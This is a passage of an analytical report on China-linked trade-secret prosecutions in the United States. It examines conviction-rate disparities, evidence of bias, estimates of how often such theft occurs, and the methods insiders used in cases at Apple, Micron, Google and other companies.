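The economists Fang and Li (2021), in *Red Scare?*, extended the count to June 2021 and added cases that appear only in Justice Department press releases. They found 253 cases with 419 defendants, 35 of them companies. China allegedly benefited in 36 per cent of the cases, but these cases have more defendants each and include 44 per cent of all defendants, which reduces the apparent conflict with Kim. The Justice Department claims that around 60 per cent of trade-secret cases have "at least some nexus to China" (quoted in Wu 2021). A nexus is a looser link than an alleged benefit, so the department's figure should be higher.

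Fang and Li published the outcomes in enough detail to show how much depends on the choice of denominator.

| Outcome by June 2021 | Chinese-named defendants | All other defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty of an offence under the act | 55 | 135 |
| Guilty only of some other offence | 14 | 41 |
| Case dismissed, or defendant acquitted | 30 | 39 |
| Fugitive | 24 | 9 |
| Pending | 36 | 32 |
| Other, such as death | 1 | 3 |
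| Total | 160 | 259 |

Prosecutors had convicted 34 per cent of the Chinese-named defendants of the crime in question. Among those whose cases had finished, 70 per cent had been convicted of some crime. The first figure counts fugitives and unfinished cases as failures to convict, while the second leaves them out and includes people convicted only of a different crime. For other defendants the figures are 52 and 82 per cent, so the Chinese-named defendants were convicted less often on either measure.

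Kim found a similar gap. Among defendants whose cases had ended, 25 per cent of those with Chinese names and 11 per cent of those with Western names were acquitted, saw all charges dropped or were guilty only of false statements and similar "process" offences. For Asian defendants whom he coded as American citizens, the figure was one in three. Kim describes these people as possibly innocent, and in places as possibly falsely accused. The second description is too strong, because he acknowledges that prosecutors sometimes drop a case for reasons other than innocence, such as a judge excluding key evidence. His figures measure how often charges failed. Some of those defendants were certainly innocent, but he cannot tell how many.

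### Sentences, bail and publicity

Kim also found large gaps in sentencing. Defendants with Chinese names received an average sentence of 27 months, against 12 for those with Western names. About half of the convicted defendants with Western names got probation instead of prison, compared with a fifth of those with Chinese names. But he could not adjust for the seriousness of the crimes. If the thefts for China involved more valuable secrets, longer sentences would be expected even without bias.

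Judges refused bail to 8.2 per cent of defendants with Chinese names and 1.6 per cent of those with Western names. Kim thinks there is little support for the fear of flight behind such decisions, since only one of the 249 defendants released on bail fled. That is good evidence about people who have already given up their passports, but weaker evidence about suspects who have not yet been arrested. Kim left 17 people out of his outcome figures because prosecutors charged them while they were abroad, and all but one were of Chinese descent.

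The Justice Department issued a press release about the charges against 83 per cent of Chinese-named defendants and 51 per cent of Western-named ones, so a list of thefts compiled from news reports will contain too many China-linked cases. In Fang and Li's data, 60 per cent of the defendants found only through press releases had Chinese names, compared with 32 per cent of those found in court records. Their main results held when they used the court records alone.

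### The China Initiative's record

The China Initiative had a worse record than the Economic Espionage Act as a whole. MIT Technology Review's 2021 database of the programme lists 77 cases, and Yu (2024), in *Criminalizing China to Criminalizing the Chinese*, puts the number of individual defendants at 148. Wu found a charge under the act in only 17 of the 71 cases on the Justice Department's public list when he went through it in August 2021. Only three of the 31 cases added after the start of July 2020 included such a charge.

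That autumn, the department gave conviction figures to the Los Angeles Times for *Why Trump’s anti-spy ‘China Initiative’ is unraveling*. Prosecutors had brought 16 cases of economic espionage or trade-secret theft since November 2018 and had won four convictions or guilty pleas. They had also prosecuted 12 people at academic institutions and won convictions against four. The programme was less than three years old and such cases are slow, so many of the remaining cases were probably unfinished.

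Some prosecutions collapsed. Guan Lei, a Chinese graduate student visiting UCLA, spent more than eight months in a Los Angeles jail. FBI agents suspected him of stealing technology for the Chinese military, but prosecutors charged him with visa fraud, lying about his military ties and destroying evidence. His supervisor told the agents that Guan worked with public data and that the laboratory had nothing worth taking. In July 2021 the Justice Department dropped his case and four similar ones within two days.

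In a commentary published with Kim's study, Carol Lam, a former US attorney in San Diego, blamed the way the programme worked. She argued that prosecutors normally choose the strongest of many possible cases, whereas an initiative sends them looking for cases that fit a result chosen in advance. John Demers, who ran the Justice Department's national security division, had told US attorneys that bringing one such case would be "great" and two "very impressive".

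The FBI's director said in April 2021 that the bureau had about 2,000 open investigations of economic espionage with ties to the Chinese government, a very large number compared with 16 prosecutions. According to MIT Technology Review, Margaret Lewis, a law professor at Seton Hall, has asked whether so few convictions mean that officials carefully discard weak cases or that they cast suspicion too widely. The totals can't answer that question, because even an honest investigator who follows up every tip will close most files without a charge.

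### The professors

Cases against university researchers account for much of the programme's poor reputation, but they have little bearing on theft from companies. *Academic Economic Espionage?* (Rowe, 2023) examined the court files of 11 professors, most of them arrested between 2019 and 2021. Eight were convicted of at least one offence, one was acquitted and two had their charges dropped. None was charged with economic espionage. The usual charges were wire fraud, tax fraud and failing to tell a grant agency about foreign funding.

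The academic conviction rate therefore looks much higher in 2023 (eight of 11) than in 2021 (four of 12). The two groups are not identical, since Rowe includes Xiaoxing Xi, who was arrested three years before the Initiative. But some of the increase must come from cases that finished in between, so it was misleading to read the 2021 figure as a failure rate. Even so, the convictions aren't evidence of theft. The judge who sentenced one of the professors said it was "not an espionage case".

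Rowe thinks espionage charges are hard to bring against academics because universities don't treat research as secret. Companies report a theft to the FBI and explain what the thief took, while in the academic cases the complaint tended to come from grant agencies. She suggests that closer contact with Temple University might have kept prosecutors from mistaking a public device for a secret one in Xi's case. Kim found that only 3 per cent of cases under the act involved academic or government research institutions.

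### A test for bias

A rising share of Chinese-named defendants doesn't show that prosecutors are biased, because people with ties to China may commit more of these thefts. A lower conviction rate is better evidence. If prosecutors charge one group on weaker evidence, more of that group's cases should fail. Fang and Li apply this test, which follows the economist Gary Becker's 1957 proposal to judge decision-makers by their results. Among finished cases, the failure rate was 30.3 per cent for Chinese-named defendants and 18.1 per cent for everyone else.

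A well-known difficulty with this test is that failure rates can differ between two groups even when prosecutors apply the same standard to both. Suppose prosecutors charge anybody whom they have at least a 60 per cent chance of convicting. Most thefts for American rivals leave witnesses and computers within reach of a subpoena, so the typical chance of conviction is 90 per cent. In thefts for a company in Shenzhen, half the evidence is in China, and the typical chance is 70 per cent. The Shenzhen cases will then fail three times as often. A fair test would compare only the weakest cases that prosecutors were willing to bring, and nobody can identify those from a court record.

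Fang and Li answer mainly with a model that other economists devised to study police searches of cars. It treats prosecutors and potential thieves as opponents who respond to each other. A prosecutor gains 1 from a conviction and loses *t*, an amount between 0 and 1, by bringing any case. A thief gains *v* if he escapes prosecution and loses *j* if he doesn't. Prosecutors gain from charging a group only if more than a fraction *t* of its members are guilty, and more frequent charges deter theft. In equilibrium, prosecutors charge with probability *v*/(*v* + *j*) and people steal with probability *t*.

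In this balance the conviction rate equals *t*, whatever the secrets are worth. On Fang and Li's figures, *t* would be about 0.70 for Chinese-named defendants and 0.82 for the rest. Prosecutors would then be acting as if a case against a Chinese-named defendant cost them less, which is how Fang and Li define prejudice.

The model suits car searches better than prosecutions. A police officer who searches a car either finds drugs or doesn't, but a prosecutor can charge a guilty person and lose. The model treats the defendant in every lost case as innocent, so it ignores the possibility that evidence is harder to get in some cases than in others.

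The study also includes a test on cases chosen as borderline. These were cases in which some defendants were convicted and others were not, along with defendants guilty only of false statements or sentenced only to probation. Chinese-named defendants in this group were about 12 percentage points more likely to have their charges fail, though the result was only weakly significant. The selection is rough, because a defendant sentenced to probation may have been plainly guilty of stealing something of little value.

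### What else could explain the gap

Official policy towards China could produce the same pattern as prejudice against Chinese people. Fang and Li concede that prosecutors may have pursued Chinese-named defendants more zealously to deter future thefts. If the Justice Department accepts weaker cases whenever the alleged recipient is in China, Chinese-named defendants will lose less often than others, because they make up three-quarters of the defendants in China-linked cases. Separating the two explanations would require comparing people with different names accused of the same kind of theft. The data contain only 17 Western-named defendants in China-linked cases and 22 Chinese-named defendants in all other cases, which is too few to support much of a conclusion.

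Haste could also weaken the evidence. Prosecutors who have to act before a suspect's plane leaves, as they did with the Apple engineers Xiaolang Zhang and Jizhong Chen, will sometimes be wrong.

If fugitives tended to be guilty, leaving them out overstates how often charges against Chinese-named defendants fail. If every fugitive in Fang and Li's data would have been convicted, charges would have failed against 24 per cent of Chinese-named defendants and 17 per cent of others. A gap of that size could arise by chance about one time in eight.

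Staying abroad does not prove that a suspect is guilty. Prosecutors indicted Ellen Chen Yeh, a former Texas Instruments employee, in 2008, and she stayed in China for five years. South Korean border officials detained her in 2013 on an international notice that the United States had requested. She returned to face trial, and after nine days a jury acquitted her on every count. Fang and Li argue that a suspect who expects unfair treatment has good reason to stay away, whether or not she is guilty.

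In the same paper, defendants with Chinese names faced an average of 4.4 trade-secret counts, against 2.6 for others, but both groups were convicted of about one. These two results are weaker than they look, because the number of counts depends on how prosecutors draft the indictment, and a plea bargain usually removes most of them. Ding, for example, was guilty on only half of his 14 counts, but the judge upheld every theft count.

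Fang and Li also compared the share prices of companies that had allegedly lost secrets with those of similar companies. When charges became public, the alleged victims' shares fell relative to the others by about 4 per cent if no defendant had a Chinese name, and by 2 per cent if one did. They infer that investors expected more of the cases against defendants with Chinese names to fail. Investors may instead have thought that a distant rival would take longer to turn a stolen secret into a competing product.

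The gap has also grown. It was about 9 percentage points up to 2012, which was not statistically significant, and 16.5 points from 2013, which was weakly significant. This fits with growing pressure on the department to bring China cases, which Lam also described.

### Nationality or ethnicity

In *Economic Espionage and Trade Secret Theft Cases in the US*, Mulvenon criticises the method and evidence of Kim's earlier study, *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”*, and argues that defendants' Chinese nationality, not their ethnicity, is the relevant factor in China-linked cases. The distinction matters because screening foreign nationals for access to sensitive work can be lawful and sometimes sensible, but treating an American as a suspect because of his surname is neither lawful nor sensible. Lewis's *Criminalizing China* also discusses the Chinese party-state, Chinese nationals and people of Chinese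 ethnicity separately.

The data partly support Mulvenon on who is charged. Fang and Li found that 102 of 159 Chinese-named individuals were not American citizens, compared with 11 of 170 with Western names. Kim's share of foreign nationals among Chinese-named defendants is lower, at 49 per cent, because he presumed that defendants were citizens unless an indictment or press release said otherwise, whereas Fang and Li also read FBI complaints and sentencing papers. Kim therefore probably counted some Chinese nationals as Chinese Americans, which makes his finding that nearly one in three charges against Chinese Americans failed less reliable.

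Sentencing also fits Mulvenon's view. Among Chinese-named defendants who pleaded guilty, American citizens were 28 percentage points more likely than Chinese nationals to receive only probation, and the citizens who went to prison served about ten months less.

His explanation accounts much less well for whether the charges hold. If nationality were the important variable, Chinese Americans should fare about as well as other Americans. Fang and Li found that charges against Chinese Americans were 13 percentage points more likely to fail than charges against other citizens, and saw no statistically significant difference between Chinese Americans and Chinese nationals. With only 57 Chinese-named citizens in the sample, a real difference could have gone undetected. Investigators may also have responded to ties that neither study recorded, since an American citizen may have been born in China,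 have family there and be considering a job there.

Nationality therefore helps explain who is charged and how long they spend in prison, but not why charges against Chinese Americans fail more often. Ethnic bias is a reasonable explanation for part of that gap, and Fang and Li's evidence for it is suggestive. But they had no measure of how strong the evidence was in each case, so their results would look much the same if prosecutors had a policy of taking more risks on China cases.

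Neither side can say whether Chinese engineers steal more often than their colleagues, because the studies don't count how many people had the opportunity to steal.

### Outcomes since 2021

On 20 January 2022 a court dismissed all charges against Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whom prosecutors had accused of hiding his ties to China. Axios' *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart* (2022) suggested that the initiative's flaws may be overshadowing a real problem of Chinese industrial espionage. The Justice Department closed the initiative that year.

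Fang and Li warned that their findings would need another look once the pending cases ended. Those cases included 36 defendants with Chinese names. If all 36 were convicted, the failure rate for all defendants with Chinese names would drop from 30 to 22 per cent, and if none were, it would rise to 49 per cent.

Four of the prosecutions described earlier in this report were still open in June 2021. Yanjun Xu was later convicted and Zhang pleaded guilty, while the judge acquitted Fujian Jinhua and the government dropped its case against Pangang. Four well-known cases aren't a fair sample of the 68 defendants with pending cases, but two failures in four give no reason to think that the failure rate has fallen since.

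### What a conviction rate measures

Prosecutors can prove more thefts even as their conviction rate falls. Suppose one prosecutor has 100 suspected thefts, charges only the ten strongest cases and wins them all. If her successor charges 50 and wins 35, the conviction rate drops from 100% to 70%, but he has proved three and a half times as many thefts. A falling rate can mean that prosecutors have lowered their standards, that thieves have become more careful, or that the cases are harder. It does not measure how many thefts went unnoticed.

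The rate is also calculated per defendant, while a forecaster wants to count thefts. The Micron case involved one body of stolen files and five defendants. United Microelectronics pleaded guilty, Jinhua was acquitted and three engineers never came to court. The charges therefore held against one of the two defendants whose cases finished, although the theft certainly happened. Xu was convicted on every count, but there is no proof that he ever got the fan-blade design he wanted.

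Fang and Li's table still offers a rough starting point for judging a new indictment. Of the 160 defendants with Chinese names, 15 per cent had fled. Among those whose cases had finished, 56 per cent were convicted of an offence under the Economic Espionage Act, 14 per cent were convicted only of something else, and 30 per cent were not convicted of anything. For other defendants the shares were 63, 19 and 18 per cent. The table groups defendants by name, and a quarter of the people in China-linked cases did not have Chinese names, so these figures only approximate the rates for thefts linked to China. They are still a much better guide than the usual practice of treating every indictment as a theft.

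## How often does such theft happen?

Any estimate of how often thieves take secrets for China has to start from the prosecutions, and it depends on three quantities that nobody has measured. On plausible assumptions, American companies suffer about 50 to 500 China-linked trade-secret thefts a year, and prosecutors charge about five. For a large technology company that is an obvious target, this could mean anything from one theft every 20 years to five a year, depending mostly on how many companies the thefts are spread across.

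### Working backwards from prosecutions

A theft leads to a criminal charge only if someone notices it, the FBI learns of it and prosecutors decide to act. Let the noticed share be the fraction of all thefts that anyone notices, the reported share the fraction of those that reach the FBI, and the charged share the fraction of those that prosecutors charge. Then:

thefts per year = charged cases per year ÷ (noticed share × reported share × charged share)

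Andrew Kim's 190 cases under the Economic Espionage Act average about 7.6 a year over 25 years, counting recipients of all nationalities. If eight in ten thefts get through each of the three stages, about half end in a charge (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51), and the true number of thefts is about 15 a year. If slightly under half get through each stage, 10 per cent end in a charge and the true number is 76. If only about one in five gets through each stage, 1 per cent end in a charge and the true number is 760.

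The count of charged cases has errors too, though they matter less. Fang and Li found 253 cases, or about 10 a year, and put the recent rate at 10 to 15. Their search of court records left out two federal districts, including the one that covers Los Angeles, because the files there can't be searched by type of charge. They recovered some of the missing cases from press releases. On the other hand, charges failed against about a fifth of the defendants whose cases had finished, and some of those people had stolen nothing. Correcting for that might lower the estimate by a fifth, whereas lowering the combined share from 10 to 1 per cent would raise it tenfold.

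### The three shares

The share of thefts that companies notice is the hardest to estimate. Asking companies doesn't help, because they can't report thefts they missed. Google locked out Linwei Ding more than a year after his first uploads, once it had learned of his start-up. If he had quietly taken a job elsewhere, Google might never have checked his uploads.

Companies and the FBI could estimate this share by pooling their records and using a method ecologists use to count the fish in a lake, which is to mark some, release them and see what share of a second catch is marked. Suppose a group of companies found 20 thefts, and the FBI independently found 10 at the same companies, including five that the companies had also found. This suggests that the companies find about half of all thefts, so the total would be about 40. The estimate would be too low if both tend to catch the same careless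 thieves, which seems likely.

Companies that do notice a theft have good reasons not to report it. Fang and Li, citing earlier work by Orozco, mention the high standard of proof in criminal cases, the risk of a long grand jury investigation and the lack of monetary damages. A company that wants money will usually sue instead. Lex Machina, a legal-data firm, has counted more than 1,000 new trade-secret suits a year in federal courts in recent years. Most have nothing to do with China, and many concern customer lists or end without any finding of theft. But if even one in ten involved a theft as serious as those prosecutors charge, there would be 100 such thefts a year, or seven to ten for every prosecution, so a combined share of 50 per cent is hard to believe.

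Prosecutors don't charge every theft they hear about, either. *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (Nowrasteh, 2021), a study for the libertarian Cato Institute, gives the example of Liu Ruopeng, who allegedly passed research secrets from Duke University to the Chinese government and founded a successful company in China on stolen work. The allegations became public, but prosecutors never charged him, and Nowrasteh suspects that their case was weak. Officials may also prefer to expel a suspect or watch him. In NPR's *As Trump focuses the FBI on immigration, counterintelligence is falling behind* (2026), Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst, said that success sometimes means tracing a network back to its source.

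These shares also change over time. Five unnamed people told NPR that many FBI field offices had filled only 50 to 60 per cent of the posts in their counterintelligence squads, because managers had moved agents to work on immigration and violent crime. The FBI called this false. If it is true, a fall in prosecutions over the next few years could mean only that fewer agents are looking for thefts.

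### Narrowing to China-linked theft

China allegedly benefited in 36 per cent of Fang and Li's cases, or 3.7 a year over the life of the act. The recent share is probably higher. Nowrasteh found that since 2010 people born in China have made up about half of those identified as committing economic espionage, trade-secret theft or conspiracy to steal trade secrets. Thirty-six per cent of 10 cases a year is about four, and half of 15 is seven or eight, so five a year is a reasonable round figure. If 50, 10 or 1 per cent of thefts lead to a charge, the true number of China-linked thefts is 10, 50 or 500 a year.

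This calculation assumes that China-linked thefts are as likely as others to end in a charge. In *What We Know—and Know We Don’t Know—About Economic Espionage and Being ‘Chinese’*, a commentary on Kim's study, Lewis warns that the proportions among prosecuted cases may not hold for unprosecuted or undetected theft.

Suppose prosecutors bring 100 cases, of which 40 are linked to China. If they charge 10 per cent of China-linked thefts but only 5 per cent of others, there were 400 China-linked thefts and 1,200 others, so China's share of thefts is 25 per cent. If the rates are reversed, there were 800 and 600, and China's share is 57 per cent. The FBI's focus on China makes the first result more likely. The second is more likely if a stolen process is easier to hide in a factory in Shenzhen than in one in Texas, where the victim can get a court to order an inspection. Nobody knows whether the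 FBI's focus or the difference in ease of hiding has the larger effect.

### Rates per company and per engineer

A company's security chief needs a rate, the number of thefts divided by the number of companies or employees at risk. No official list of obvious targets exists, so the table uses round numbers for the size of each group. The table counts every China-linked theft as involving a company or employee in the chosen group, so its rates for the smaller groups are somewhat too high.

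| Thefts that lead to a charge | China-linked thefts a year | Average per company, 1,000 targets | Average per company, 100 targets | Yearly rate per employee, 5 million with access | Yearly rate per employee, 500,000 with access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 1 in 100 years | 1 in 10 years | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 10% | 50 | 1 in 20 years | 1 in 2 years | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
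| 1% | 500 | 1 in 2 years | 5 a year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Every row starts from the same five prosecutions, but the highest rate for a company is 500 times the lowest. The estimate of hidden thefts changes the rate by up to a factor of 50, and the choice of denominator multiplies that by up to 10.

These are averages, and some companies will have several thefts while others have none. If thefts occur at random, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−*m*), where *m* is the average number a year. A company that averages one theft every two years (*m* = 0.5) therefore has a 39 per cent chance of at least one in any given year, rather than 50 per cent.

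A small 2019 survey by CNBC, an American business broadcaster, offers a rough check. Of 23 companies on its panel of chief financial officers, seven said that Chinese firms had stolen their intellectual property in the past decade, and about one in five said it had happened in the past year. If the risk was the same each year, seven in 23 over a decade implies a chance of about 3.6 per cent a year, close to the table's figure for 50 thefts among 1,000 companies. At one in five a year, however, almost nine in ten companies would have had a theft within the decade. The two answers are compatible only if theft had recently become much more common, if the same few companies were repeatedly victims, or if people remember recent thefts better. "Intellectual property" also covers copied products and infringed patents, so some respondents may not have meant trade-secret theft.

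A rate can mislead even when its denominator is well chosen. On the Apple car project, about one in 1,700 people with access was charged, a higher rate than all but one of the employee rates in the table. A fair rate would also include all the secret projects at other companies where nobody was caught.

Nowrasteh uses a much broader denominator. He estimates that a person born in China and present in the United States had a 1 in 403,589 chance each year of committing an espionage-related crime and being caught, compared with 1 in 13.1 million for a native-born American. His denominator for people born abroad is the resident population plus each year's temporary visitors, so it includes tourists and children who had no access to a chip company's files. The rate for engineers must be much higher in both groups. The gap between the groups would probably shrink if he compared people in the same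 jobs, because Chinese visitors and immigrants include many students and researchers in technical fields.

### What the official counts measure

The larger figures that officials quote don't solve the problem. The Justice Department says that about 80 per cent of its economic espionage prosecutions allege a benefit to the Chinese state, but these prosecutions are few. Prosecutors charged only 49 of Fang and Li's 419 defendants with economic espionage, and 393 with ordinary trade-secret theft (some faced both charges). Since economic espionage always requires a link to a foreign state, the 80 per cent figure mainly shows which government prosecutors suspect most often.

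The department's other figure is that 60 per cent of trade-secret cases have "at least some nexus to China". This covers many more cases but uses a looser test. Neither percentage can show how often theft happens, because four cases out of five and 400 out of 500 are both 80 per cent.

The FBI's counts of open investigations look more like a measure of how much theft there is. In 2020 Christopher Wray, then the bureau's director, said it had about 1,000 investigations into Chinese attempts to steal American technology. He also said that year that half of its roughly 5,000 counterintelligence cases were related to China, according to OODA Loop, a security news site. On those figures, technology theft made up about 40 per cent of some 2,500 China cases.

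In April 2021 Wray gave Congress a figure of 2,000, which the Los Angeles Times described as cases of economic espionage. KION's *FBI opens a new investigation into China ‘every 10 hours’*, which appears to cover the same testimony, says only that the investigations "tie back to the Chinese government". If that is what he meant, the figure should be compared with the previous year's 2,500, and the apparent doubling from 1,000 may only reflect a change in what he was counting. In January 2022 he referred to more than 2,000 investigations into Chinese attempts to steal "our information or technology", the South China Morning Post reported, and "information" could include government secrets and personal data.

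Wray also told Congress that the number had risen by 1,300 per cent in a few years, which implies that the FBI started with about 140 cases. Theft may have grown over that time, but it is unlikely to have grown fourteenfold, and an agency that assigns more agents to a problem will open more cases on it.

Even so, the FBI's figures give a rough idea of the share of thefts that are charged. Agents open a new China case every 10 to 12 hours, or between 730 and 880 a year. If 40 per cent concern technology, that is about 300 to 350 a year, compared with five prosecutions. Prosecutors would be charging fewer than 2 per cent of the thefts they heard about if every one of those investigations concerned a real theft, and about 15 per cent if only one in ten did. If the 15 per cent figure is right, and people notice half of all thefts and report half of those, prosecutors charge just under 4 per cent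 of all thefts, and there are about 130 China-linked thefts a year. Most other reasonable guesses would give a total between 50 and 500.

Since then the FBI has publicized arrests. Kash Patel, its current director, told a Senate committee in September 2026 that counterintelligence work had led to more than 130 arrests in 18 months. Sixty were linked to China, or 40 a year, an increase of 88 per cent on the 18 months before the Trump administration took office, according to the Taiwanese news report *中國威脅》川普政府上任以來逮捕中國間諜人數增加88%* (洪, 2026). But the FBI's China work also covers attempts to influence politicians, bribery of officials who hold state secrets and the recruitment of scientists, and the report does not give the number arrested for alleged theft from companies.

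Other recent claims are harder to use. In July 2026 Patel announced the arrest of 113 spies without giving a period or a baseline, as IBTimes UK's *US Facing New Threat Wave?* pointed out. He also posted a video claiming that the FBI had secured the expulsion of 62 Chinese spies in 2026, a rise of 933 per cent, according to ABC Color's *EEUU "neutralizó" a 113 espías activos y expulsó a 62 efectivos chinos* (2026). If the percentage is right, the earlier figure was six. The increase is more likely to come from a decision to expel more people than from a tenfold rise in spying.

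The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, keeps a public list of reported Chinese espionage in the United States. Its 2023 edition had 224 entries since 2000, or about 10 a year. The list includes hacking and thefts from the government as well as thefts by company insiders, but leaves out civil suits between companies. It is useful for finding cases, but like the court records, it is a weak measure of frequency because it contains only what became public. Some entries are also unproven allegations.

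### Counting spies and pricing thefts

Nowrasteh's study is the broadest attempt to count individual spies. He identified 1,485 people who committed espionage or related crimes on American soil between 1990 and 2019, 276 of them for China. More than half of the 1,485 had broken the Arms Export Control Act, often by smuggling guns to Mexican drug cartels. Excluding those cases leaves 670 people, 175 of whom acted for China. Of those 175, 109 engaged in what he calls commercial espionage, against companies and other private bodies. That is fewer than four a year, close to an estimate of about five China-linked prosecutions a year.

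He acknowledges that the database leaves out companies, hackers abroad and anyone who directed a theft without entering the country, and that it includes people still awaiting trial. He adds that prosecutors under political pressure to find spies may charge marginal suspects, while officials may quietly overlook spies from friendly countries such as Israel and France. The number of Chinese-born spies he identified rose from 17 between 1990 and 2003 to 167 between 2004 and 2019, but he warns that the government finds the spies it is looking for. His classifications also differ from the charges. He lists economic espionage as the most serious crime of 102 people, while Fang and Li found only 49 defendants charged with it over a slightly longer period.

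The study tested whether a ban on Chinese immigration and travel would be worth its cost, so Nowrasteh had to estimate the cost of each spy. He deliberately chose high figures. He assumed that a spy who steals from the government costs $10 million, a little more than the Soviet Union paid the CIA officer Aldrich Ames, adjusted for inflation. He assumed that a commercial spy costs $250 million, the largest award he could find in an American trade-secret case. The average award was less than $5 million.

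In 2019 the government identified seven Chinese-born people who had committed economic espionage or trade-secret theft, so he put the cost of their crimes at $1.75 billion. He estimated that a ban would cost $48.8 billion in its first year and would have to stop 195 such spies a year to break even. He concluded that a ban would cost more than it saved even if there were many times more unidentified spies than identified ones.

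That conclusion is less secure than it sounds, because 195 is only 28 times seven. If fewer than about 3.6 per cent of commercial spies come to light, there are more than 195 a year, and by his own cost figures a ban that stopped them all would pay for itself. A combined share of 1 per cent would be well below that threshold. The conclusion holds, though, if the average theft costs about as much as the average court award. At $5 million each, a ban would have to prevent almost 9,800 thefts a year, far more than even the highest estimate in the table. A ban would also do nothing about the 38 per cent of China's spies in his data who were born elsewhere, including 65 native-born Americans.

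Multiplying the estimates of 50 to 500 thefts a year by $5 million gives an annual loss of $250 million to $2.5 billion. At $250 million per theft, the range is $12.5 billion to $125 billion. The total therefore depends even more on the assumed loss per theft than on the number of hidden thefts. Court awards are a doubtful guide to that loss, because they come only from cases that a victim noticed, took to court and won. Nowrasteh counts a loss for each person, so a theft by three colleagues counts as three losses. What a company loses may also differ greatly from what the thief's new employer gains.

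## How were the secrets taken, and how were the thefts found?

In most of the prosecuted cases linked to China, employees copied files, moved them to a personal account or device and prepared to work elsewhere. Their employers usually found out after the files were gone, often because the employee had resigned or done something conspicuous. Thieves who went unnoticed may have behaved differently.

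The table compares nine cases. The information on the last three, which involve engineers at Motorola, Ford and Boeing, comes mainly from Bloomberg Law. The detection times run from the first known or alleged taking to the date by which the employer or the authorities had found out, so several are upper limits.

| Case | Who took it | Material | Route out | Recipient | State role shown | How it came to light | First taking to discovery | Outcome |
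|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple: Xiaolang Zhang | Circuit-board engineer | Car-project files, two boards, a server | Wife's laptop; hardware carried out | None shown; he was joining XPeng | None | Evasive resignation, then logs | Days, for the files | Pleaded guilty; 120 days |
| Apple: Jizhong Chen | Hardware engineer | Photographs, some 2,000 files (alleged) | Camera, personal drive | None shown | None | Colleague saw him taking photographs | At most about 7 months | Charged; pending in 2024 |
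| Apple: Weibao Wang | Software engineer | Car project's source code (alleged) | Home computer, external drive | None shown | None | Access logs, read after he left | 21 months | Charged; fled to China |
| Micron | Engineers who moved to UMC | Recipes for memory chips | Files carried to UMC | UMC | Not proven; Jinhua acquitted | Searches in Taiwan | Up to 16 months | UMC pleaded guilty; $60 million fine |
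| GE Aviation | Engineer courted by Yanjun Xu | Five training documents | Personal laptop taken to China | MSS (intended) | Proven | FBI inquiry into the trip | Under 6 months | Xu convicted of conspiracy and attempt; 20 years, later commuted |
| Google: Linwei Ding | Software engineer | 1,255 documents on AI computing | Personal cloud account | None shown; he had his own start-up | Charged; judge acquitted | Company inquiry, then news of his investor pitch | About 19 months | Convicted of theft; just under a year; on appeal |
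| Motorola: Hanjuan Jin | Engineer back from medical leave | Thousands of documents | Laptop, thumb drive, paper | None shown | Charged; judge acquitted | Airport search | Caught leaving for China | Convicted of theft; four years |
| Ford: Xiang Dong Yu | Product engineer | 4,000 documents | External hard drive | Beijing Automotive, on his work laptop there | None | Arrest on his return to the US | Up to four or five years | 70 months |
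| Boeing: Dongfan Chung | Engineer | Space shuttle, rocket and aircraft papers | Paper kept at home | Chinese state (intended) | Proven | FBI search of his house | Possibly decades | Convicted; 188 months |

### How the material left

None of these thefts required hacking. Insiders were the defendants in more than 90 per cent of the prosecutions Bloomberg Law counted up to 2012. *Spotlight On*, a Carnegie Mellon University study by Collins, Spooner and colleagues (2013), examined 29 cases in which insiders used computers to steal from American organisations for recipients in China and other countries. In the cases where the method was known, no insider had used malware or exploited a software flaw.

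"Authorised access" describes only about half of the thefts in which Collins and colleagues knew what access the thief had. In 11 of those 21 cases, the thief had permission to see the stolen material. In six the thief had an account on the system but no permission for those files, and in four the thief had no account and relied on bribes, stolen passwords or deceiving colleagues. Most of the thieves also took material unrelated to their own work, as Jin did at Motorola. Tighter limits on who could open which files might therefore have reduced some of the losses, though they would have done little about Wang, who worked on the code he allegedly took.

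Most of the material went to a personal account or device. Chen's method, photographing a screen, is harder to trace because it leaves no record of a file transfer. ITIF's *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), a think-tank report on Chinese economic espionage, describes a clearer example of this method. Xiaorong You, an engineer at Coca-Cola, signed a statement in August 2017 that she had kept no trade secrets. That same month she opened files on coatings for food packaging and photographed the screen. At her next employer, Eastman Chemical, she photographed laboratory equipment, and when she learned that Eastman planned to fire her, she uploaded its secrets to her Google Drive. A jury convicted her of economic espionage in 2021.

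In about 70 per cent of the prosecutions where the purpose was clear, according to Bloomberg Law, the thief wanted the secrets for a start-up or for use at a new employer that did not know about them. Collins and colleagues seem to give the foreign recipient a larger role, classing 18 of their 29 thefts as influenced by it, but they counted any sign of contact as influence. In 12 of those 18 they could not tell who had made the first approach, and in only six did the recipient clearly approach the thief and provide money or technical help. The recipient could therefore have started anywhere from a fifth to three-fifths of the 29 thefts.

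Thieves stole for an organisation in their country of birth in 16 of the 18 cases the recipient influenced, compared with five of the 11 in which the thief acted alone. Xu's office also looked for people with connections to China. This evidence gives some support to Mulvenon's view that nationality is the key variable, although birthplace is not the same as nationality. It also suggests that nationality is a better guide to whom recruiters approach than to which engineers steal on their own initiative.

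Mulvenon also analyses the tradecraft, or working methods, that economic espionage and trade-secret theft have in common. In the table, the shared methods are familiar to any office worker, such as copying files to a drive or uploading them to a cloud account. Only Xu used an alias, a cover job and a meeting in a third country. The Diplomat's *Uncovering Chinese Espionage in the US* (2018) describes an analysis of tradecraft in 274 cases since 2000, but its definition of espionage covers traditional spying as well as trade-secret theft. Conclusions from this mix may make engineers look more like trained agents than they were.

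Collins and colleagues found that the thieves tried to hide what they were doing in 27 of the 29 cases they studied, including by lying at exit interviews, logging in under other people's names and deleting files. Such precautions might fool a busy manager but would not survive an investigation. Two telecoms engineers kept their names off their start-up's papers, got mobile phones in their spouses' names and had business cards printed for aliases, but investigators found stolen hardware in one man's basement. A chemist wiped the temporary files from his work laptop but left a hidden file containing a banned copying program and 44 gigabytes of data.

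### The weeks around resignation

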